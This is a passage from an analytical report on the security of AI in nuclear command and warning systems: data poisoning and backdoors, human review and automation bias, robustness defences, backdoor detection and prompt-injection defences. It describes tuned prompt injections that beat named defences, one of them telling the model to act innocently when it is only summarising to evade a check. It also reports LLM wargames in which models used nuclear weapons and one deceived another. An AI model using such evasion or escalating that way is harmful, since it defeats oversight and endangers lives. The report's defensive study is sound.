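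They say the larger hope would require rivals to have equally good intelligence, peaceful intentions and justified confidence in the system. They also warn that a state that thinks it can predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens decision time or reduces human involvement in a launch.

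Filtering that interpreted sensor data better might have prevented the false alarms of 1960 and 1983, when sensors mistook natural signals for missiles. The usual explanation for 1983 is sunlight reflected from high cloud. Filtering would not have prevented the alarms of 1979 and 1980, when the false data entered after the sensor stage. It could also ease officers' routine work. Hart and Goldwater describe a constant struggle to keep the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the officers with irrelevant detections.

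But a filter that reduces accidents would also make deception more rewarding. Officers who handled many doubtful detections each year had plenty of practice in doubting them. If software removed nearly all of these, officers would lose most of that practice, and the filter's strong record would give them more reason to trust the rare alarm that remained. An opponent who could get a false signal past the filter would benefit from that trust.

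In peacetime, accidents are the main danger, and a filter would probably make war less likely as long as officers could still see the unfiltered data. It is much less clear whether a filter would make war less likely during a confrontation with a capable opponent. Nobody has measured the effect in a nuclear warning system in either situation.

### Should states poison their rivals' AI?

Some writers see the weaknesses of military AI as an opportunity. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data used to train rivals' military models. He wants the intelligence agencies to do this as covert action, which could begin in peacetime but requires a formal presidential finding and notice to Congress.

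He argues mainly that poisoning is fairly cheap, while finding and repairing the damage is expensive. Poisoning could weaken an enemy's reconnaissance and targeting before a war. Even the suspicion of it would help the attacker, since an enemy that distrusted its targeting software might go back to slower human methods. He proposes applying the principles of the law of war from the beginning, so that planners would target military models and spare civilian ones.

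Conti acknowledges that rivals could do the same to the United States, which he considers particularly exposed because its military models rely on open, commercial and foreign data. He adds that an enemy might keep using a corrupted system and blame Washington if it killed civilians. He believes careful targeting and oversight can contain these risks.

This argument is serious for a model that aims artillery, but much weaker close to nuclear forces. Conti counts a greater "risk of operational miscalculation" by the enemy among the benefits. A miscalculation might waste a salvo on a battlefield, but in a warning centre it might lead to a launch at the United States. He also includes command-and-control systems among the legitimate targets, and many of these serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

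Avin and Amadae explain how a victim could mistake such an attack for one on its nuclear forces. The attacker may intend a purely conventional operation, not knowing that the satellite or intelligence system it targets also supports nuclear command. But a state preparing a first strike would want to blind its enemy's warning and surveillance systems beforehand, so a government that found tampering in them would have to consider whether a strike was coming. It could not tell from a corrupted image model whether the intruder had meant to hide tanks or missiles.

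A state could react severely to an attack on the AI in its nuclear command systems. Wehsener and colleagues note that Russian doctrine treats an attack on nuclear command and control as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. In their Los Alamos National Laboratory paper *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, or how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be.

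A possible exception is a state that could confuse the software hunting for its submarines or mobile missiles. By Geist and Lohn's reasoning, that state would feel safer and have less reason to fire early. It could try to interfere with a rival's tracking models without affecting the rival's warning models, but the same satellites and image models may serve both purposes. A planner also could not assume that the damage from poisoning would stay within the intended scenario, because in the Dutch experiment on pictures of tanks, the poisoned detectors made mistakes on clean pictures too.

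The attacker would also have little control over when the sabotage was discovered. Poison planted in a quiet year could stay in a model until the victim searched for it, and a government is most likely to search during a crisis. It might then mistake an old operation for a new one and conclude that an attack was close. The attacker could hardly reassure the victim without admitting to the sabotage and to knowing which systems were affected. This danger is one reason for proposals that states pledge not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

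## Would a human in the loop notice?

Governments considering AI for nuclear command usually promise to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must act before any consequential step, and some have made this a formal commitment. An opponent who fools the model must then also get past that person, but requiring someone's approval doesn't give them the means to tell a sound output from a corrupted one. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by attacking them, argues that engineers should evaluate human review like any other security control rather than assume it works.

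*Position* (2025) reviews research from 2021 to 2025 on attacks and defences, and concludes that little of it considers how an attacker might exploit the habits of the people who use a model. Most of the evidence below therefore concerns people reviewing ordinary machine errors, whereas an opponent would try to produce errors that are harder to spot.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

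Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. A person makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, and an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives.

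In nuclear warning, an officer who accepted a false report of missiles would commit an error of commission, and one who dismissed a true report would show algorithm aversion. Errors of omission are the hardest to prevent by review. If an opponent has found a way to make a model discard real launches, the officer has no report to question and will notice the launches only if someone is also watching the unfiltered data.

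A good record makes automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes it risky to rely on reviewers to catch a backdoor, because the model's users may have seen years of good results before the trigger appears.

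### The players who preferred human advice

The 2023 crisis exercise described by Wehsener and colleagues gave some reason to hope that officials would be sceptical. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it as part of a project for the State Department. The four main rounds added AI step by step, and two shorter ones introduced attacks on the decision-support system and a rival that was catching up.

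Some players said they trusted human advice more because leaders have learned how far to doubt a human intelligence report but have no such feel for an algorithm's output. Several others warned that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence is. The players had few problems with a tool for reducing casualties, but a tool that estimated the risk of escalation was much more controversial.

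However, the policy specialists tended to distrust systems they found hard to understand, whether or not they had found anything wrong. They could not tell whether the systems in the scenario were realistic, while the AI researchers doubted that some of them were. Such general distrust is a poor filter for false warnings. A reviewer who rejected half of all warnings at random would stop half of the false ones, but also half of the true ones.

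The exercise was a discussion among specialists, and its findings do not include how often players correctly told good outputs from bad ones. Wehsener and colleagues also leave it to later research to measure the gap between trust in people and trust in machines.

### What experiments on trust have found

Experimental results are more mixed. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made some recommendations wrong.

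People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to defer to it. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how well they caught its mistakes.

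Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The paper's headline rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

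The cadets' training may explain the difference, though the study can't prove it. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds. The public managed 52 per cent, when guessing between two answers would give about 50. Practice scores did not separately predict who followed wrong advice, though it seems natural that people who can do a job themselves would be harder to mislead about it.

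The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about

236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524

easy rounds with AI advice. The study counts 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer that the AI has just confirmed is not rejecting its advice.

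An attacker might also exploit people's trust in tested systems. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Trusting a tested system more is normally sensible, but a backdoor can survive ordinary tests, and reviewers will then trust the compromised model more because it passed.

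Experienced personnel may be more sceptical than cadets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the team found no automation bias, and that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die.

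This is good evidence that soldiers don't always rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions, but weaker evidence that they would catch a manipulated one, because preferring a human source is different from spotting a false report. Shereshevsky also stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. The gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. More detail helps if it is true, but *When AI Persuades* (2026) examines an attack in which an adversary manipulates only the explanation accompanying a wrong recommendation.

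The closest evidence on strategic decisions comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), which surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in high-level deliberations. Officers' stated preferences may differ from how they would act in a crisis.

### Advice with no right answer

The aircraft in these experiments were either friendly or hostile, so a participant could check the answer. Advice about how to handle a crisis is harder to judge, and researchers have studied such advice by having language models play wargames.

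*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts, playing in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. The players advised a president on a fictional confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Of the game's 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

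An official would therefore have found much of the models' advice familiar, which could make the rest easier to accept. Two of the models were more likely than the experts to let an AI weapon choose targets automatically. The simulated discussions also contained little real disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

Small changes to the briefing mattered more. In one test, the researchers added the president's priorities, in order: protect US personnel, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 then chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often. The experiment had no attacker, but one who could insert a line into a briefing might be able to shift a model's advice in the same way.

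Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. Actual use was less common, though still frequent:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
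|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column includes both deliberate and accidental all-out war. Only Gemini chose it, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

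For nuclear command, the effect of deadlines may matter most. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't completely separate the two effects. Even so, an official who had tried the model only in exercises without deadlines would have seen it act much more cautiously than it did with them.

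The models also deceived one another. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear strike, just after Gemini had cited that record to predict that GPT-5.2 would hold back. This shows that a model can misread an opponent that has built up a misleading reputation, but the deception was ordinary bluffing within the rules. The game as Payne describes it has no poisoned data, planted triggers or injected instructions.

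In both studies, the models made the choices themselves, so the results can't show how often an adviser or a president would reject a bad recommendation. They suggest that a reviewer could have trouble recognising manipulation, because models that nobody had tampered with already made aggressive and changeable choices.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the incident as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

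Their one-sentence account doesn't establish whether the crew distrusted the computer, misread it or simply expected an attack. Whichever it was, the people in the loop made the error even though correct information was available. The accident shows that a reviewer needs more than suspicion of machines. An opponent could exploit that suspicion by persuading a crew that their system had been compromised when it hadn't.

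### The school in Minab

The best-documented recent case of people failing to catch bad information in an AI-assisted system is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Nobody has suggested that an opponent manipulated the data.

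As of September 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the building was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another were war crimes.

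Almost everything known about the role of AI comes from press interviews with unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that an old record still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown a separate school for years. An analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff then loaded the old record into Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges more than 150 data sources for commanders.

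According to these officials, some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm. The team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

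Others dispute how much AI was to blame. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) blamed people for giving Maven stale data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting doesn't show that AI alone decided to attack the school, and that Central Command's chief says people make the final decisions.

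These accounts are compatible. If the officials are right, a false record passed through a process that normally involves analysts, lawyers and commanders, and none of them stopped it. An opponent who planted a false record would hope for the same result. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it has caught some. The feature could help, but it also gives staff more reason to expect the software to do their checking.

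### What a reviewer needs

According to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, how much protection a human reviewer provides depends on several factors, including whether the reviewer has independent evidence, enough time and the ability to challenge the AI. These are all hard to provide in nuclear warning.

Independent evidence matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose that three officers each miss a manipulated output one time in five. If each has separate evidence and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

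0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1 per cent. If all three look at the same screen, whatever fools the first officer will probably fool the others, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent. The officers in 1980 could compare a false display with data that came directly from the sensors. A warning centre that adopted a learned model would need to keep such a feed, and someone would have to watch it even when the model reported nothing.

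Officers also need enough time to look at that evidence. In Blair's schedule, the warning teams must make their first judgement about six minutes before ground radars can provide the best independent check. The president decides later, when more evidence is available, but hears a briefing and doesn't examine the sensor data. A rule that only the president may order a launch therefore puts the required human where a manipulated output is hardest to recognise.

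To know how a model fails, and not just how AI works in general, a warning officer would need to have seen it make mistakes, including the kinds an attacker might cause. A good model makes few mistakes, so officers would rarely see one in normal work. Commanders could plant false outputs in exercises to give officers practice and measure how often they notice. These exercises would still not cover attacks that their designers had not thought of.

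Finally, officers must be free to disagree, and their disagreement has to reach someone who can act on it. At Minab, an analyst reportedly saw that the site had changed, but that information didn't reach the people choosing targets. Procedures can also discourage dissent. Kahn and colleagues note that if an organisation orders its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors are the organisation's fault and not a bias in the operator. But more freedom to overrule the machine would not have saved Flight 655, because the people who shot it down were already free to overrule the machine and did so.

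## Can models be made to resist attack?

Human reviewers will miss some manipulated outputs, so developers also try to make the models harder to manipulate. They can train a model on examples of attacks, check its data, or search the finished model for backdoors. These defences make attacks more difficult, but none removes the weakness, and several make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

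### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. This is a minimax problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ the maximum over *d* in *D* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the model *f*, and *y* is the correct label for the training input *x*. As before, *D* is the set of changes *d* that the attacker may make, and *L* is the loss.

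The developer picks the parameters that minimize the largest loss an attacker can cause by changing the input. Nobody can find the attacker's best change exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. Running ten steps of this attack adds about ten gradient calculations to each round of training.

The truck model from earlier shows why making a model resist attack lowers its accuracy. An attacker who could shift each pixel by 0.02 lowered the score by 2.0. To resist, the model must score every truck picture above 2.0 or rely less on pixels that are only weak evidence of a truck. A pixel that is 0.01 brighter on average in truck pictures helps a little with ordinary pictures, but an attacker can shift it by twice that difference. A model that stops using such pixels is harder to fool but slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

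The standard public measure is RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks defended models by how many test pictures they still classify correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures used in the RAND experiment, and lets the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 steps. The first three rows below come from RobustBench in late 2020. The last row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust.

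| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Early adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best model in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The best model dates from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard. Its developers adjusted a model that somebody else had already trained, and *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that this raised its accuracy under attack from 73.71 per cent to the record. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the best model's accuracy under attack is lower, at 62.12 per cent, even though the attacker may change each pixel only half as much.

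Models probably cannot achieve a perfect score. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people classify only about 90 per cent of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, because the attack changes the rest so much that the original label no longer fits. It also estimates that the methods of the time would not solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

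The best undefended model gets 99.5 per cent of ordinary pictures right and the most robust one 93.6 per cent, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of the difference comes from the models' designs. When Bunzel compared each defended model on this test with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy was 7.6 percentage points instead of 12.0. Even the smaller loss would matter in nuclear warning, because real nuclear attacks are so rare that ordinary errors cause nearly all the alarms. A defence against deception could therefore make accidental false alarms more common.

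Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes attacks that change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. When the strongest of these attacks changed 20 of a picture's roughly 1,000 pixels, a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel kept 8.5 per cent accuracy, while a model trained against sparse changes kept 34.8 per cent. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models also fail when someone merely shifts or rotates the picture.

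This limit is serious for military use because the opponent chooses the attack. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, warns that defences built for known attacks do not work against novel ones. The retraining that cancelled the effect of RAND's simulated radar reflectors had the same limit, because the team tested it on the same attack used in the retraining.

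### Randomized smoothing

Developers have often overestimated how well their defences work. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models, most were over ten points less robust than their developers had reported. Four of the published defences on the 2020 leaderboard kept less than 1.5 per cent accuracy.

A mathematical guarantee would avoid this problem, and randomized smoothing provides one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any model that copes well with random noise. They make many copies of an input, add different noise to each, run them all through the model and take the most common answer. They prove that this answer cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than a certified radius:

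R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- σ is the strength of the noise.
- p_A is the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer.
- p_B is the share that get the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.99 gives about 2.33.

Say that σ is 0.5, and that 99 per cent of the copies of a picture come out as "truck" and 1 per cent as "launcher". Then

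R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

If the vote were 80 to 20, the radius would be only about 0.42.

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. If an attacker changes a picture slightly, most of its noisy copies could equally have come from the original, so the vote can shift only a little. The formula gives the largest change that cannot reverse the vote in any model that would have produced the same vote shares, so the result holds regardless of how the model works inside.

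The radius measures the total size of a change. To calculate that size, square the change to each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 covers turning one pixel from black to white, or changing 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps of 255. The earlier attack on the truck picture moved 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, which comes to

√(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2.0,

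so it lies outside the certified radius of 1.16, although a person would barely see it. The patch, which moved 400 pixels by 0.5, has a size of 10.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of their ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, and 12 per cent at 3.0. Later developers improved on this by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of software behind many image generators. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, compare that method at two noise levels with their own, which chooses the noise level separately for each picture:

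| Noise level | Certified at radius 0.5 | At radius 1.0 | At radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen for each picture | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides detail in the picture. Choosing the noise level for each picture is a compromise, and neither fixed level is best at all three radii.

Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies. In Blair's schedule, the warning teams have about three minutes after the satellite's detection to make their first report. A government could split the copies among many chips. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times as fast, but it replaces much of the sampling with an approximation of the model, so its results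 depend on how accurate that approximation is. A plain vote among 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, but it doesn't produce a radius.

An attacker can also exploit the voting by altering an input so that the vote is too close to call, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The system then declines to answer, which might be enough for an opponent who only wanted to use up a president's few minutes.

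### Why the guarantee doesn't cover decoys

Adversarial training and smoothing protect a model's answer against small changes to a genuine input. If an opponent builds a decoy, the sensor records a different object, and almost every number in the recording may differ from what an empty scene would have produced. The distance between the two recordings would usually be far larger than any radius in the table.

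The guarantee also covers only an answer's stability, so a certified answer can still be wrong. If a decoy looks enough like a warhead for the model to classify it as one, smoothing may certify that answer with a large radius. The model would then make the same mistake even if the recording changed slightly.

False tracks are a similar case. If an intruder feeds a recorded launch into the network, as happened by accident with a training tape in 1979, the model ought to classify it as a launch, so even a perfectly robust model would raise the alarm. To prevent a false alarm, the operators need to know where the data came from and whether an independent sensor detected the same launch.

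### Checking the data

A simple way to protect training data is to record its origin. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) stressed the chain of custody of data and labels in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Capabilities*, written for a working group of US defence and intelligence organisations. They complained that most research defended the model and neglected the steps before it. A developer can store a digital fingerprint of each file and use it later to check that nobody has altered the file.

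The National Academies also suggest "zero trust", a security approach in which every user, device and program must prove its identity and show that it has permission each time it requests data. This would make it much harder for an intruder to get from an office computer to a model's training data.

Provenance records can't show whether a recorded event was genuine. A foreign government can stage a test launch in front of an American satellite, and the recording will have a perfect chain of custody. Models that keep learning in service are especially exposed. Shipp and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" attack, in which an opponent changes the traffic on a network so gradually that the defender's software learns to treat malicious activity as normal. A developer can prevent this by freezing the model, but a frozen model slowly becomes less accurate as sensors and surroundings change.

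Developers can also screen the data. The Dutch AutoDetect filter did this for pictures, but had trouble finding small patches. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests a screen for network defence, one of the more promising uses of AI in nuclear command. The screen protects a language model that classifies network traffic by looking up similar past cases. The attacker relabels records of past attacks as harmless. The screen compares each record with typical examples of every class, and moves it down the list of similar cases if it resembles an attack more than its label suggests.

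The screened system did as well as it had on clean data when 1 per cent of the records were poisoned, and kept 57 per cent of its clean performance when 30 per cent were. But the check relies on the attacker changing only the label, so an attacker who also disguised the record's contents might get past it.

Screening a deployed model's inputs is difficult because the screening software is often another learned model, and an attacker can search for an input that fools both. Written rules based on physics are harder to get around. For example, a rule could reject any track that accelerates faster than a rocket can. This would stop crude fakes, but not a decoy on a real rocket.

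### Searching for backdoors

A buyer often receives a finished model without its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor by examining the model alone. The programme started in 2020, and from 2022 the teams also tried to remove backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding backdoors.

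Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, especially when the analyst has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. In large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

In trigger inversion, the analyst searches for a small pattern that would make the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. If a tiny patch makes the model label nearly every picture a "speed-limit sign", someone may have planted that trigger. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, though it needs far more computation.

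The search can't cover every possible trigger. A black-and-white square of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or more than 10³⁰. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that nobody could test a model against all possible triggers.

TrojAI also found that models that nobody has tampered with can contain "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts like the snow in the earlier launcher example. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut as if someone had planted it. A positive result is therefore harder to interpret, because it may come from sabotage or from poorly chosen training pictures. The difference might not matter much when choosing a model for a warning system, since either flaw would be a reason to reject it, but it would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether a rival had sabotaged the model.

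Detectors developed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work. Removing backdoors was even harder, because the teams could weaken a backdoor but could not be sure they had eliminated it without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis", because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Their findings give a defence ministry little basis for certifying a commercial language model as clean. A small image model whose whole training history the ministry controls is a much better candidate for certification.

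### Separating trusted from untrusted text

Defences against prompt injection try to stop a language model from following instructions contained in a document it is meant to treat as information. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users who try to get around a model's restrictions. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had usually tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or with general attack software not adapted to the defence.

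Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence. In their main automated methods, a language model proposes an attack, a program scores the result, and the best attempts guide the next round. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives results for seven of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success of tuned automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
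| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens the text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

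Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2 per cent of the time, and against the two defences at the top of the table as little as 1 per cent of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office rules. One was a supposed company policy requiring the assistant to delete a certain file before rescheduling a meeting. To beat MELON, the attack included an instruction to behave innocently if the model was only summarising the text, which is the model's task in MELON's second run.

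On a subset of the tests, the human participants as a group succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

These attackers had advantages that an enemy of a classified system would lack: plenty of computing power, many attempts and, when attacking the detectors, access to their confidence scores. The National Academies doubt that attacks needing free access to a model are practical against well-protected military systems, though they accept that an attack built on another model may still work. A foreign agency that planted one document and never saw the result would surely succeed less often. But the agency could buy the same commercial model to practise on, and could plant thousands of documents.

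Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, which stop careless attackers. Training on a fixed list of attacks failed in their tests, but they note that adversarial training, which searches for new attacks at every step, has given image models some protection. Such training is harder for language models because the search is slow and unreliable. A defender therefore has no good reason to assume that a language model will ignore instructions in an enemy's text.

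### Limiting the harm of a fooled model

A determined attacker may fool any of these models, so designers also have to limit the harm a fooled model can cause. The simplest way is to give the model a narrow role. A language model that reads foreign news doesn't need permission to send messages or change files. If it can only choose from a short list of labels, an injected instruction can make it choose the wrong label but can't make it leak a document. Similarly, if an image filter ranks detections without deleting any, the officer can still find one that it wrongly ranked last.

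A second safeguard is to run a conventional algorithm alongside the language model. Apurba and colleagues recommend this for network defence, mainly because their language model was much less accurate than older methods. On the same test cases, a conventional classifier scored 0.68 out of 1 and the undefended language model scored 0.27, on a measure that gives every kind of traffic equal weight. They suggest using the conventional classifier for speed and accuracy and the language model for explanations.

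For missile warning, the benefit of using a written-rule algorithm alongside a learned model depends on how the designer combines their outputs. Suppose the written-rule algorithm catches 95 per cent of launches, and an opponent can make the learned model miss all of them. The system still catches 95 per cent if either program can raise the alarm, but none if both must agree. If the opponent instead makes the learned model report false launches, a system that needs only one program to raise the alarm passes on all of them, while a system that needs both passes on only those that the written-rule algorithm also reports.

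This is the always/never dilemma again, and no rule for combining the outputs solves it. The system could show officers both results and mark where they disagree, but the officers would then have to spend time working out which to believe. Both programs also use the same sensor, so the arrangement protects against a flaw in the model but not against a decoy that fools the sensor. Guarding against decoys still requires a second kind of sensor, as RAND's researchers recommended.

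The National Academies describe watchdog software that compares a model's output with preset limits and takes control when the output goes outside them. They suggest simulating a backdoor attack to check that the watchdog reacts. Such software would catch a sudden count of 10,000 missiles, or a count of zero satellites when many are overhead, but a skilled opponent would aim for an output within the limits.

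The last safeguard is a fallback system that the watchdog can hand control to and that works with the AI switched off. This requires maintaining the older software and giving officers regular practice with it. Doing so is expensive, and a government that bought AI partly to reduce staff will be tempted to let the old system decay.

The fallback, warning without AI, has to be good enough to rely on in a crisis, because an opponent may be able to choose when it takes over. Anyone who can make the model decline to answer, or persuade its users that someone has tampered with it, can force the switch at the worst moment. If the fallback is then too slow or too inaccurate, the opponent gains a considerable advantage without having to make the model report a missile that doesn't exist.

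## What would a learned model have to pass before it entered a nuclear command system?

The US armed forces must certify software before using it in nuclear operations. This is part of nuclear surety, the programme of safety, security and control measures for nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. The rules suit learned models much less well than they suit programs that an inspector can read and that stay the same for years. Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its parameters, and developers usually want to keep retraining it.

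### The surety standards

The current policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). Its four standards call for measures that prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion when a weapon is in an accident
2. deliberate arming, launch or release without a valid order
3. accidental arming, launch or release
4. unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorised use of a weapon

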